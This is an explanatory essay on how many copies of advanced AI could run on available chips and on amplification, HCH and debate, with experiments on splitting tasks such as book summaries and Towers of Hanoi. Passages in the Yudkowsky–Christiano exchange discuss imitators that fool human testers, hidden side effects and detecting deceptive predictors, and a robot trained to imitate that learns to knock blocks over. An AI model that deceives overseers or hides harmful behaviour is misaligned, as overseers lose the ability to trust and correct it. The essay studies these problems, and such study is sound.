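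Greenblatt's figure is low because he assumes AI labour costs ten times an expert's wage, or $3,000 an hour. Epoch puts the cost of an hour's debugging at $1 to $10, and at that price the same budget would pay for 6 million to 60 million workers. But debugging for an hour is far easier than matching a leading researcher, and nobody knows how much the harder work will cost when a model can first do it. That price is probably the most important unknown in the table.

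All the results also count hours of work, not how much the copies would achieve if they had to share one project.

### How much computing power there is in 2026

The supply of chips has grown quickly since these estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, four times as many as a year earlier. Google DeepMind was using about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers.

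Half of 1.74 million is 870,000, compared with the 480,000 Epoch used in its count of digital workers. With everything else the same, the estimate rises from 7 million workers to 13 million. Epoch expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold again in 2026, which would mean about 50 million workers by the end of that year. This update is crude because newer models may use more or fewer operations per token and tokens per task.

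The total for one company also leaves out most of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide, and the five leading developers probably used less than half of them. If all 16 million ran models as OpenAI's did, they would support about 230 million digital workers. Karnofsky, by contrast, counted only the computing power used for a single training run. If one company had the only human-level system, it could probably outbid everyone else for the chips it didn't already have, since it could use them to do paid work. Existing contracts and government controls might slow it down.

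The newest estimate is based on memory instead of operations. According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. In its newsletter, Epoch compares this with the American workforce and asks whether there will be enough work for so many agents.

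An agent here is a running copy, which is a different unit from a human worker. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second, about the speed of the best current models, produces 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours. That equals the work of 18 people by Epoch's measure of human thought, but between half a person and five people by its measure of finished software tasks.

People are already using much of this capacity. According to Epoch, Google's AI models processed about 980 trillion tokens in July 2025. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) puts the figure for May 2026 at 3.2 quadrillion, more than three times as high. The figures do not measure how many of these tokens went to doing a person's work and how many to answering casual questions.

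### Why speed and copies compete for the same chips

A company can use its chips to run many copies slowly or fewer copies quickly. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works out the exchange rate. To produce one token, a chip has to read all the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them. Reading is usually the slow part, and the chip can use the weights for many copies each time it reads them. If the texts are short and everything runs on one chip, the time per token is the larger of two terms:

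time per token = max(*pN*/*B*, 2*Nb*/*C*)

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* the number of bytes per weight, *B* the number of bytes the chip reads per second, *b* the number of copies it serves together, and *C* the number of operations it does per second. The first term is the time spent reading the weights, which does not depend on the number of copies. The second is the time spent on arithmetic, which grows with each copy added.

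A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 chip can read 3,300 gigabytes a second, so it takes about 5 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, and a copy can generate about 200 tokens a second. In the same 5 milliseconds, the chip can do the arithmetic for about 300 copies. Running only one copy therefore leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused, and running more than about 300 starts to slow them all down.

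To make each copy faster, the company has to spread the weights over several chips, so that each chip reads only part of them. The chips must then exchange results several times in each layer, which takes longer the more chips there are. Beyond a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower. Exchanging results also takes longer when there are more copies, so a company that wants top speed has to run fewer copies at a time.

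Raising the speed of each copy can sharply reduce the number that can run, as Erdil's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, show. At a setting that balances cost against speed, eight H100s serve 58 copies at 61 tokens a second each. The model's highest speed is 122 tokens a second, which takes 48 chips for a single copy. The same 48 chips could run 348 copies at the slower speed. The last few tokens per second are the most expensive, and smaller increases in speed cost much less. Anthropic's fast mode, for example, only doubles the price.

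Dean finds the same pattern for a chip he expects to exist in 2027. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens. A company would choose the fast copies for a long chain of reasoning it needs quickly, and the slow ones for almost any work it can divide up.

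For the same reason, multiplying the counts in the table by today's speeds would count speed twice. Epoch's figure of 7 million workers is a total amount of thinking divided by the amount one person does. If the copies run at 30 times human speed, about 230,000 of them would do the same total.

Copies have also been easier to add than speed. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips has raised the speed available at a given cost per token by only about 25%, while OpenAI's stock of computing power has quadrupled in a year. Larger models are also slower, and in those that use all their weights for every token, the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed.

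One way to run a model faster is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token. Special chips can increase speed further. Dean lists one from Cerebras that reads its memory about 5,800 times as fast as an H100. But each chip holds only 44 gigabytes and costs $2 to $3 million, so a 2,000-gigabyte model would need 46 of them, costing around $100 million.

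### Expensive first copies and falling prices

Karnofsky's calculation treats the compute needed to run a human-level system as fixed by its size. But developers can also improve a model's work by using more inference compute, the computing power used to run it, for instance by letting it think for longer. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task to reach human level, its developer can run it on only 1% as many tasks at once, which would reduce Karnofsky's 300 million copies to 3 million.

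The factor could be larger than 100. Ord notes that OpenAI's demonstration of o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, and a factor of that size would reduce Karnofsky's estimate to 30,000 copies. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 post, also uses the running cost of o3 to question Karnofsky's scenario. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* lists fewer simultaneous copies among the likely effects of inference scaling.

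Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. If so, the growth Karnofsky expects, in which copies earn money that pays for more copies, couldn't begin until each copy stopped running at a loss. Ord sees a possible benefit in the high cost, because researchers could study the systems, and world leaders could see them at work, before they had much effect on society.

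How long this would last depends on how fast prices fall. Epoch measured the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year. At that rate, a system that cost ten times as much as a human expert would match the expert's price in about 11 months, and one that cost 100 times as much would do so in less than two years. Greenblatt's three months would require much faster progress, which he expects once AIs do the research.

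Epoch reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026 because of strong demand, so the savings must come mostly from models that need less computation for the same result. It isn't clear that these savings carry over from test questions to work that takes days, where a model has to keep track of much more. Some of the savings may also come from training small models on the output of stronger ones, and the small models would have less to learn if the strongest were only human-quality.

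Ord's argument is a good reason to expect few copies at first, but it gives little reason to think the number would stay low, especially if the ceiling holds. While better models keep arriving, companies use much of their computing power to run the newest and most expensive ones. If quality stopped improving at the human level, they could use every saving to run more copies. If savings continued at the present rate, Greenblatt's 20,000 experts would become more than 3 million in two years without any extra chips.

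## The theory of amplification

The best-developed theory of how copies could work together on a hard problem comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who published much of it while at OpenAI. His scheme is usually called iterated distillation and amplification. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, presents it as a way to exceed human ability while keeping the relative safety of imitation.

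### How a model learns from a team of its own copies

In Cotra's example, a person trains a first model to work as a personal assistant by imitating her. The model can't do anything she can't, but it is faster, and she can run many copies of it. In the amplification step, she does the job again, but asks one copy to find a time for a client's team meetings, another to choose the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget. Each copy quickly returns a result about as good as she would have managed with more time. With their help, she makes better decisions than she could alone.

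The team is slow and expensive to run, so a second model learns to give the team's answers directly, a step called distillation. The person then works with copies of the second model, a third model learns to imitate that better team, and so on. Each model only imitates, but it imitates a person who has better help than in the previous round.

Cotra assumes that the first model is already close to human level, but the scheme can start from nothing. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the model begins by answering at random and the person ignores it. It learns to copy the simple answers she gives unaided. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and the model learns those answers too. To save her time, another model learns to do her part of the work, which is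 choosing the sub-questions and combining the answers. (They tried this only on toy problems that a hand-written program could split up, so it remained open whether people can split up real ones.)

Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that taught itself to play far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves, a search procedure consults the network many times to look further ahead, and the network then learns to predict the move the search will choose. The score at the end of each game shows whether the search is finding better moves. Amplification is for questions that have no such score, like which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The only standard is the person's judgement about which sub-questions to ask and how to weigh the answers.

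Christiano and colleagues expect copies to be easier to coordinate than people. Copies have no office politics or conflicting interests, and they can work one after another on a task that a human team would struggle to share. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because the next model can learn from ten copies even if they do only 10% better than one. Gains of 10% a round would multiply to more than tenfold after 25 rounds, but they would disappear if each new model fell about 9% short of the team it was imitating.

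### HCH, an idealised tree of people

Christiano also described what the process would approach if every imitation were perfect. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), he imagines a man named Hugh who can question a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

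Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, gives a more formal description in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He writes Amp(*M*) for a person who answers questions with access to a model *M*, and training repeatedly makes *M* imitate Amp(*M*). If the imitation ever became perfect, training would have nothing left to change:

*M* = Amp(*M*)

A model that satisfies this equation is HCH.

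*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up reasoning, gives a small example. Someone who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 asks one helper for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019. They reply 1,505,700 and 250,950. She asks a third to add those two numbers and the remaining 5,019, and gets 1,761,669. The helpers can ask helpers of their own, and nobody has to do a long multiplication.

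If each person has ten helpers, as in the example of the 100-hour report, but there are six levels below the top, the number of people is:

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111

If everyone works for one day, the tree does more than 4,000 working years of thinking, and the person at the top sees only ten answers. If everyone can ask all ten questions at once, the final answer arrives in about a week. If each question depends on the answer to the previous one, no two people can work at the same time, and the work takes 1,111,111 days, or about 3,000 years. HCH avoids this delay by assuming that helpers answer instantly.

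Distillation can provide some of the benefit of the tree without running it. A comment under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that with two helpers per person, the model in round *n* in effect imitates a group of 2^*n* − 1 people. With ten helpers per person, seven rounds are enough to imitate a group of 1,111,111. Each round adds a level to the tree, but during training the person only does the job of one member with ten helpers.

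The definition of HCH is circular, and a reader of Christiano's post objected that many different machines might satisfy it, some of them weird. For example, if every Hugh repeated his machine's answer, any answer would be consistent with the definition. The tree has a definite answer only if its members answer the questions they can and split the rest into easier ones, so that the splitting eventually stops.

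Christiano considered HCH the best available definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he saw plenty of problems with it. He also noted that a single model predicting what HCH would say is limited by its own predictive ability, however large the tree it imitates. He guessed that a version trained by reward could reach that limit, but that one trained by prediction probably could not. Amplification might therefore raise a ceiling set by human-written training data, but not one set by the model's size or design.

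### What the theorems prove about perfect players

It is hard to prove anything about people, so theorists replace the person with a simple program and calculate which problems the whole system could solve. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, the program can solve the problems in a class called P. If someone else supplies a solution and the program only has to check it, as with a finished sudoku, it can handle a class called NP, which is probably much larger.

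*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a judge. It proved that if both debaters play perfectly and the number of rounds is polynomial, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

Their example is counting primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 170 primes below 1,000, of which 95 are below 500. (The true total is 168.) The other debater, Bob, replies that the error is in the upper half. Alice has to split that half into two smaller ranges and give a count for each, and Bob again picks the one that is wrong. After about ten rounds they are disagreeing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Each further round doubles the range a debate can cover,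 so a hundred rounds would be enough for all numbers up to 10^30.

A tree of helpers can solve the same class of problems if the number of levels is polynomial. With two helpers per person and 100 levels below the top, the tree has more than 10^30 members, but each handles only a few short questions. Debate can be much shallower than the tree when there are many options to compare. In a debate about the best holiday destination, Alice names one and Bob wins if he can name a better one. A tree needs more levels as the list of destinations gets longer.

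Later work extended these results. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites a proof that debate reaches a still larger class if debaters can cross-examine each other. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* considers trees whose members can use pointers, short labels that let them pass on long documents without reading them. His *Weak HCH accesses EXP* shows that trees without pointers reach a larger class than earlier results had established.

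| Arrangement | Class of problems | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | P | Problems solvable in polynomial time |
| The program checks a proposed solution | NP | Problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time |
| Debate with polynomially many rounds, or a tree with polynomially many levels | PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory |
| HCH without pointers and with no limit on depth | EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time |
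| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time |
| HCH with pointers | R | All problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time and memory |

The table shows that a group could, in principle, solve problems far beyond any of its members, even if each member can do only modest calculations.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". Their judge has limited ability but never makes a mistake, and their debaters have unlimited computing power. No real machine can play perfectly on large problems from the lower rows of the table, unless these classes turn out to be much easier than almost all computer scientists believe. If the safety argument also depends on perfect play, and training can only produce imperfect play, then the argument doesn't apply to any system that somebody could build.

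### What changes when the players have limits

When the debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can break an easy question into sub-questions that neither can answer. The honest debater may know that the argument contains an error but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose spontaneously in early debate experiments.

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem by making the debaters write out their whole argument. An honest debater then needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and a person has to check only a small, fixed number of steps. But somebody has to produce the full argument first, so the method loses the main attraction of recursion, that nobody has to look at most of the tree.

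*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back recursion. One debater splits the claim into parts, and the other only estimates how likely each part is to be true. The honest debater can now win with about as much computation as the opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. An early version of the paper defined this stability condition wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

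*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) calculates how much the stability of an argument matters. Suppose Alice defends a statistical method by claiming that 66 of the 99 papers on it support it, when a majority would be enough. If her conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrong or must not support the method, so Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random. If she instead claims that 50 of the 99 support it, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and Bob would have only a one-in-50 chance of picking it.

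In their protocol, Bob wins immediately if he can show that Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks one of her supporting claims, more often the ones that matter most, and she has to defend it with further evidence in the same way. After *d* levels, a person judges the last claim. The chance that a wrong answer is exposed in one debate is at least:

1 / ρ^*d*

Here ρ measures fragility, and is at most 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50. With three levels and a ρ of 4, Bob wins at least one debate in 64, so about 290 repetitions would have a 99% chance of exposing a wrong answer. Checking the whole tree would take 99^3 judgements, or almost a million. With a ρ of 50, Bob's minimum chance of winning a debate falls to one in 125,000.

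Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask people for their judgements and has no information about how they reach them. Recursion with fallible judges therefore works well for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, and badly for long chains of reasoning in which every step must be right. Mathematics has many such chains, but a proof checker can replace the human judge there.

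If each of the 1,111,111 copies in a tree of imitators makes a mistake one time in a thousand, the tree contains about 1,100 mistakes. If the final answer needs every part to be right, it will almost certainly be wrong. Asking several copies each question and taking a majority vote would remove most of these errors if they were independent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the copies share.

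The theorems also don't show that a model trained to imitate people will behave like them when it can't match them exactly. In his essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If its training rewards it for doing the same thing as the person, its best policy is to knock the blocks over every time, because that matches the person in 5% of trials and stacking them slowly never does.

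Christiano was attracted to imitation because a perfect copy "never does anything you wouldn't do". This isn't guaranteed for an imperfect copy such as the robot. Its users wouldn't even want that guarantee, because the most useful thing the robot can do is stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. The most obvious fix, in his view, is to have someone rate the robot's attempts and train it to get high ratings. But this is reinforcement learning, which brings back the risks that imitation was supposed to avoid.

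### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In the spring of 2018, Christiano offered a $10,000 *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Around the same time, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the approach, and Christiano added replies to it. Yudkowsky warned that he might be misunderstanding the approach but thought its problems were severe.

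Yudkowsky's first objection is that good parts need not make a good whole. He pictures a bureaucracy of people who each live for a single day and pass messages without anyone seeing the overall plan. He compares it to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who understands no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following written rules. Yudkowsky says the room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the man still can't use it to order the food he likes. Similarly, kind people who each operated one small part of a computer would have no influence over what its program did, because none of them would understand the program.

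Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that a system with good parts must be good. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he wrote, using the term for an AI's pursuit of goals its users don't want. In his view, harm comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search hard for whatever scores well by some measure. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no harmful search, combine them in ways that don't add any, and repeat. This answers the comparison with the Chinese room only if people can recognise harmful search. Christiano agreed that well-meaning members could still set up a harmful search, and that "we're back to square one" if they do.

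Yudkowsky's second objection is a test case. He asks how any number of agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day and then ceases to exist.

The term refers to a way of training neural networks. Ordinary training calculates which way a model's error slopes and moves the weights a little downhill. Knowing how the slope itself changes would allow better steps, but the full table of this information, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, which is a trillion entries for a model with a million weights. Hessian-free methods obtain the necessary information without writing out the table. Yudkowsky chose the example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain the idea well enough for somebody without calculus to use it.

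He expected the agents to succeed only by running a program that none of them understood, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer by hand. If so, their good intentions would have no effect on the result. He also doubted that any number of people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

In reply, Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that even people who each had little time would eventually reach good enough answers. He saw the disagreement as being about whether thinking can be divided into small parts, and wanted to settle it by experiment. AI systems in 2018 were far too weak to invent new algorithms, so he proposed finding simpler tasks on which the two sides expected different results, and trying those.

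Christiano's answer doesn't settle the test case. A worker with one day can read only a day's worth of notes, so an idea that takes a month to learn can't pass to the next worker unless someone finds a way to divide it into parts that make sense separately. Today's language models would do better on it than Yudkowsky's agents because they have already learned calculus from textbooks. For them, his question applies to ideas that nobody has had yet, which are the ones that would matter most for scientific progress.

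He also worries about how the agents would know whether they were improving. Suppose a network plays better Go with more time to think, but only up to a point. A second network that learns to immediately reach the first one's conclusions, and then thinks for longer still, won't necessarily play any better. AlphaGo Zero could keep improving because it learned from who won. Amplification has no outside score, so it can only go as far as the original person's judgement would go with unlimited time. Christiano agreed but didn't see this as a serious limit, because he thinks unlimited time would take people far enough.

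Yudkowsky's third objection is about exact imitation, which he considers the most interesting part of the proposal. Ordinary tests can show that a program solves Rubik's cubes, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's properties. However, exact imitation can take more ability than the person has, a point Yudkowsky later made about language models too. He says it would be easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar couldn't distinguish from his. Similarly, people are far more intelligent than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could imitate people exactly would probably be more intelligent than any of them, so people would have to build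 a dangerous machine before they could build the safe imitation.

Christiano "totally" agreed, and said he had never planned to rely on exact imitation. He proposed to detect hidden side effects by having a smarter system examine a weaker one, with access to its internal workings. He would also look for situations in which the system was likely to behave badly, or for proofs that it wouldn't. He considered both problems hard, and said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if somebody showed that either was impossible.

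Yudkowsky's fourth objection is that an inexact imitation may lose the safety of the original. He thinks this depends on the kind of error. An imitation of Christiano that differed only in having an IQ five points lower would probably be safe. An imitation that merely fooled human testers could have any property that the testers couldn't detect. A reader called Eli summarised these two objections as a dilemma, in which exact imitators need to be superintelligent already, while inexact ones are either not very intelligent or not reliably safe.

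Christiano designed his scheme for inexact imitation of people. He expected his imitators to "mess up all over the place" and wanted a system that could become much less competent without becoming dangerous. The scheme's safety therefore depends on tools for examining and testing the models, not on their resemblance to people, and those tools did not exist yet.

They also disagreed about how many samples of human thought would be needed to guard against deception. Christiano had once suggested training a million different predictors and comparing them with real people, to find and remove any that were trying to deceive their users. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take at least 14 million samples, each a day of human thought, and make the system a million times slower. Christiano replied that he had become pessimistic about this method, though he thought it would need far fewer samples.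 He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and said that even a tenfold one would be almost hopeless.

By the end, Yudkowsky thought the scheme could produce a safe and powerful AI only for somebody who already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because so few ideas addressed any part of the problem directly. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real but thought the alternatives faced them too.

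### Wentworth's comparison with bureaucracies

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment theory, later argued that people are optimistic about HCH because they misunderstand why bureaucracies fail. People commonly blame officials' selfish motives, which copies of one well-meaning person would not have. But in the organisations where Wentworth has worked, most people meant well. Government intelligence services, like the tree in HCH, exist to support decision-makers at the top, and as far as he knows they are no less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies.

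In his view, the real shortage is of good ways to divide up problems. A useful division lets people work on one part without knowing much about the others. People rarely find new divisions like this, and anyone who could do so reliably would make a lot of money. If he is right, copies that avoid office politics remove only a minor obstacle. The transit example from Christiano and colleagues divides neatly into costs, usefulness and risks because planners have long compared transport projects, but a new kind of problem has no established division to start from.

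Wentworth also thinks that some work can't be delegated. A manager who can't tell an expert from a prestigious fraud can't solve this by hiring an adviser, because choosing the adviser takes the same knowledge. And if she describes the problem badly, nobody below her can correct it, because only she knows what she meant. Software engineers often run into this when they build exactly what a client asked for and find that the client needed something else.

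One defender of HCH replied that the tree is wasteful, as these arguments show, but that HCH was never supposed to be efficient. The person at the top could pass the question undivided to an imaginary scientific community, in which rival teams tried different approaches and criticised each other's work. More than 99% of the effort could go into catching mistakes. Wentworth answered that the person at the top would still need to know which mistakes to look for, since a tree that had overlooked an important question would look just like one that hadn't. The defender wasn't persuaded that a carefully chosen team would miss anything vital, but he was less confident about systems that somebody could actually train, because they wouldn't have the resources for such elaborate checks.

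## Experiments that split hard tasks into small pieces

Christiano wanted experiments to settle whether people can divide hard thinking into small parts. Ought ran several, using people in place of models. Other researchers then tested the idea on models, and by late 2025 one team had used a small model to make more than a million correct moves in a row. In most of these experiments, someone already knew how to split the task.

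### Judging film reviews a few lines at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw a few hundred characters of text could together judge a claim about a whole film review. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, wrote that the goal was to learn whether approaches like amplification and debate are viable.

An expert (an Ought employee) read a full film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step. For example, a judge might decide how likely a subclaim was from 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal.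 The group accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 claims. People who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With subclaims, the group classified 34 of the 49 claims (69%) correctly. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones. When judges saw only the main claim and a few quotes, accuracy was 65%, so the subclaims may not have helped. These figures are biased upwards because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Three other rules gave 67%, 59% and 55%, and rejecting every claim would have given 51%.

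Ought attributes these results mostly to missing context. In one example, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. Other parts of his review made this clear, but no 200-character quote did. Rebuttals could contain only quotes, so nobody could point out that an argument lacked evidence. Many steps were also still complicated, and judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

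True claims often failed because the evidence for them was spread out. In one review, a paragraph describes a decent woman suffering one small cruelty after another. The paragraph as a whole shows that Ebert liked the film, but no single sentence does. Ought expected larger trees, clearer instructions and rebuttals in the experts' own words to help with this.

The group did better than people guessing without evidence, but worse than one person reading a page. The "correct" answers came from an expert who had read the review, which could be 5,000 characters long. That expert also chose the pieces, following instructions to pick claims that suited a two-level argument, so the judges had help that the members of a real tree would have to give each other.

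Ought also had people solve maths problems in relay, each continuing from the notes others had left. In the comments on *solving math problems by relay*, an organiser wrote that he couldn't conclude much about the larger scientific question. He had mainly learned how to design such work, for instance by deciding what form an answer should take before handing over part of a problem.

### The first tests with models

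For their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose five puzzles that a hand-written program could split into smaller questions. In one, the model had to work out where an item would end up after many repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items. It could look up the result of a single shuffle. The program split a question about 20 shuffles into one about the first ten and another about the next ten, and the model learned from the combined answers.

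The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a similar network trained on the correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question, but it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while the other network needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is encouraging for amplification because it suggests that showing a model how to split a problem can take far fewer examples than showing it how to solve one. However, the experiment did not compare the model with a person, and the puzzles were unusually easy to split. Two correct answers about ten shuffles always give the correct answer for 20, but a verdict on a film review can be wrong even when it is based on two correct judgments.

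OpenAI tried a more natural task three years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a version of GPT-3 that could read only about 1,500 words at a time to summarise books of more than 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. It also saw earlier summaries to help it follow the story. People trained it by writing and comparing summaries of parts, so they never had to read a whole book.

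The researchers tested it on 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, as did some human summaries, but on average the model's were significantly worse. They also scored lower than its summaries of individual parts, because mistakes accumulated as the model combined those into a summary of the whole book.

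The model often lacked context, as Ought's judges had. When someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up slowly. Each sign of growing resentment between two characters may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even if the resentment matters to the whole book.

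A version of the model that learned only by imitation did worse than one that also had reinforcement learning. Two of the eight sentences in the model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir are about a woman named Laura who has cancer, and none mentions that he won an election. Still, splitting the task into a tree of smaller ones let the model summarise books about 70 times longer than it could read at once. Newer models can read most novels in one go, but still can't do this with longer material.

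### A million moves without a mistake

The most impressive result comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and can use a third peg as extra space. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution were reliable only up to five or six disks, and six disks take just 63 moves.

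Meyerson and colleagues had each call to the model make a single move. Each call received the rules, the previous move, the current position and a simple strategy. If the previous move was with the smallest disk, the model had to make the only legal move with another disk. Otherwise, it had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Its move and the new position then went to the next call. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without the extra training that reasoning models get, so it is closer to a pure imitator than those models are.

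Even a small error rate would ruin such a long task. With a 0.1% chance of a mistake on each move, a model would complete a ten-disk puzzle of 1,023 moves about 36% of the time. Its chance of making a million correct moves would be:

0.999^1,000,000 ≈ 3 × 10^−435

Voting can fix this if copies make their mistakes independently. If three copies each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is:

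3 × 0.01^2 × 0.99 + 0.01^3 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

But this would still leave about 300 mistakes in a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues therefore required a lead of three votes. Copies keep voting on a move until one answer has three more votes than any other. If each copy is wrong with probability *q*, and all the wrong copies give the same answer, the chance that the wrong answer reaches a lead of *k* votes first is:

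1 / (1 + ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^*k*)

The table gives the average number of mistakes in 1,048,575 moves.

| Method | 1% error per copy | 0.1% error per copy |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10,486 | 1,049 |
| Majority of three | 312 | 3 |
| Lead of three votes | 1.1 | 0.001 |

The small model's error rate was around 0.1%, and it solved the puzzle without a mistake. In theory, the method could solve much longer puzzles, because at that error rate each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 1,000 times less likely. A puzzle with a billion moves would need a lead of only four votes.

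Voting is practical only if the steps are tiny. If each call made 10,000 moves, a copy with a 0.1% error rate per move would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, and the system would need a huge number of attempts before enough of them matched.

Even with tiny steps, the run used a lot of computation for what it produced. It took more than three million calls and, judging by the length of typical responses, about 0.8 to 2.4 billion tokens. A short computer program could have solved the puzzle almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, because their aim was to measure how reliably a model could follow instructions. They also found that the small model would be thousands of dollars cheaper than the other commercial models they considered, including ones that made fewer mistakes.

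### Mistakes that copies share

The voting formula assumes that each copy is more likely to be right than wrong on every move. If 60% of copies make the same mistake, more voting makes the result worse. The wrong answer wins 77% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and 98% of the time with a lead of ten.

This almost happened at move 10,241. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some copies read one list backwards. They thought disk 14 was at the top of a peg when it was at the bottom, so they moved disk 13 onto it. It took 18 votes for the correct answer to get far enough ahead. The copies that made this mistake also disagreed about how to write the new position, which split their votes between two wrong answers.

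Meyerson and colleagues reduced the mistakes that copies shared by discarding any response that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Long responses were wrong about 10% of the time, because a copy that got off track tended to repeat itself without making progress. This filter misses wrong answers that are short and correctly formatted.

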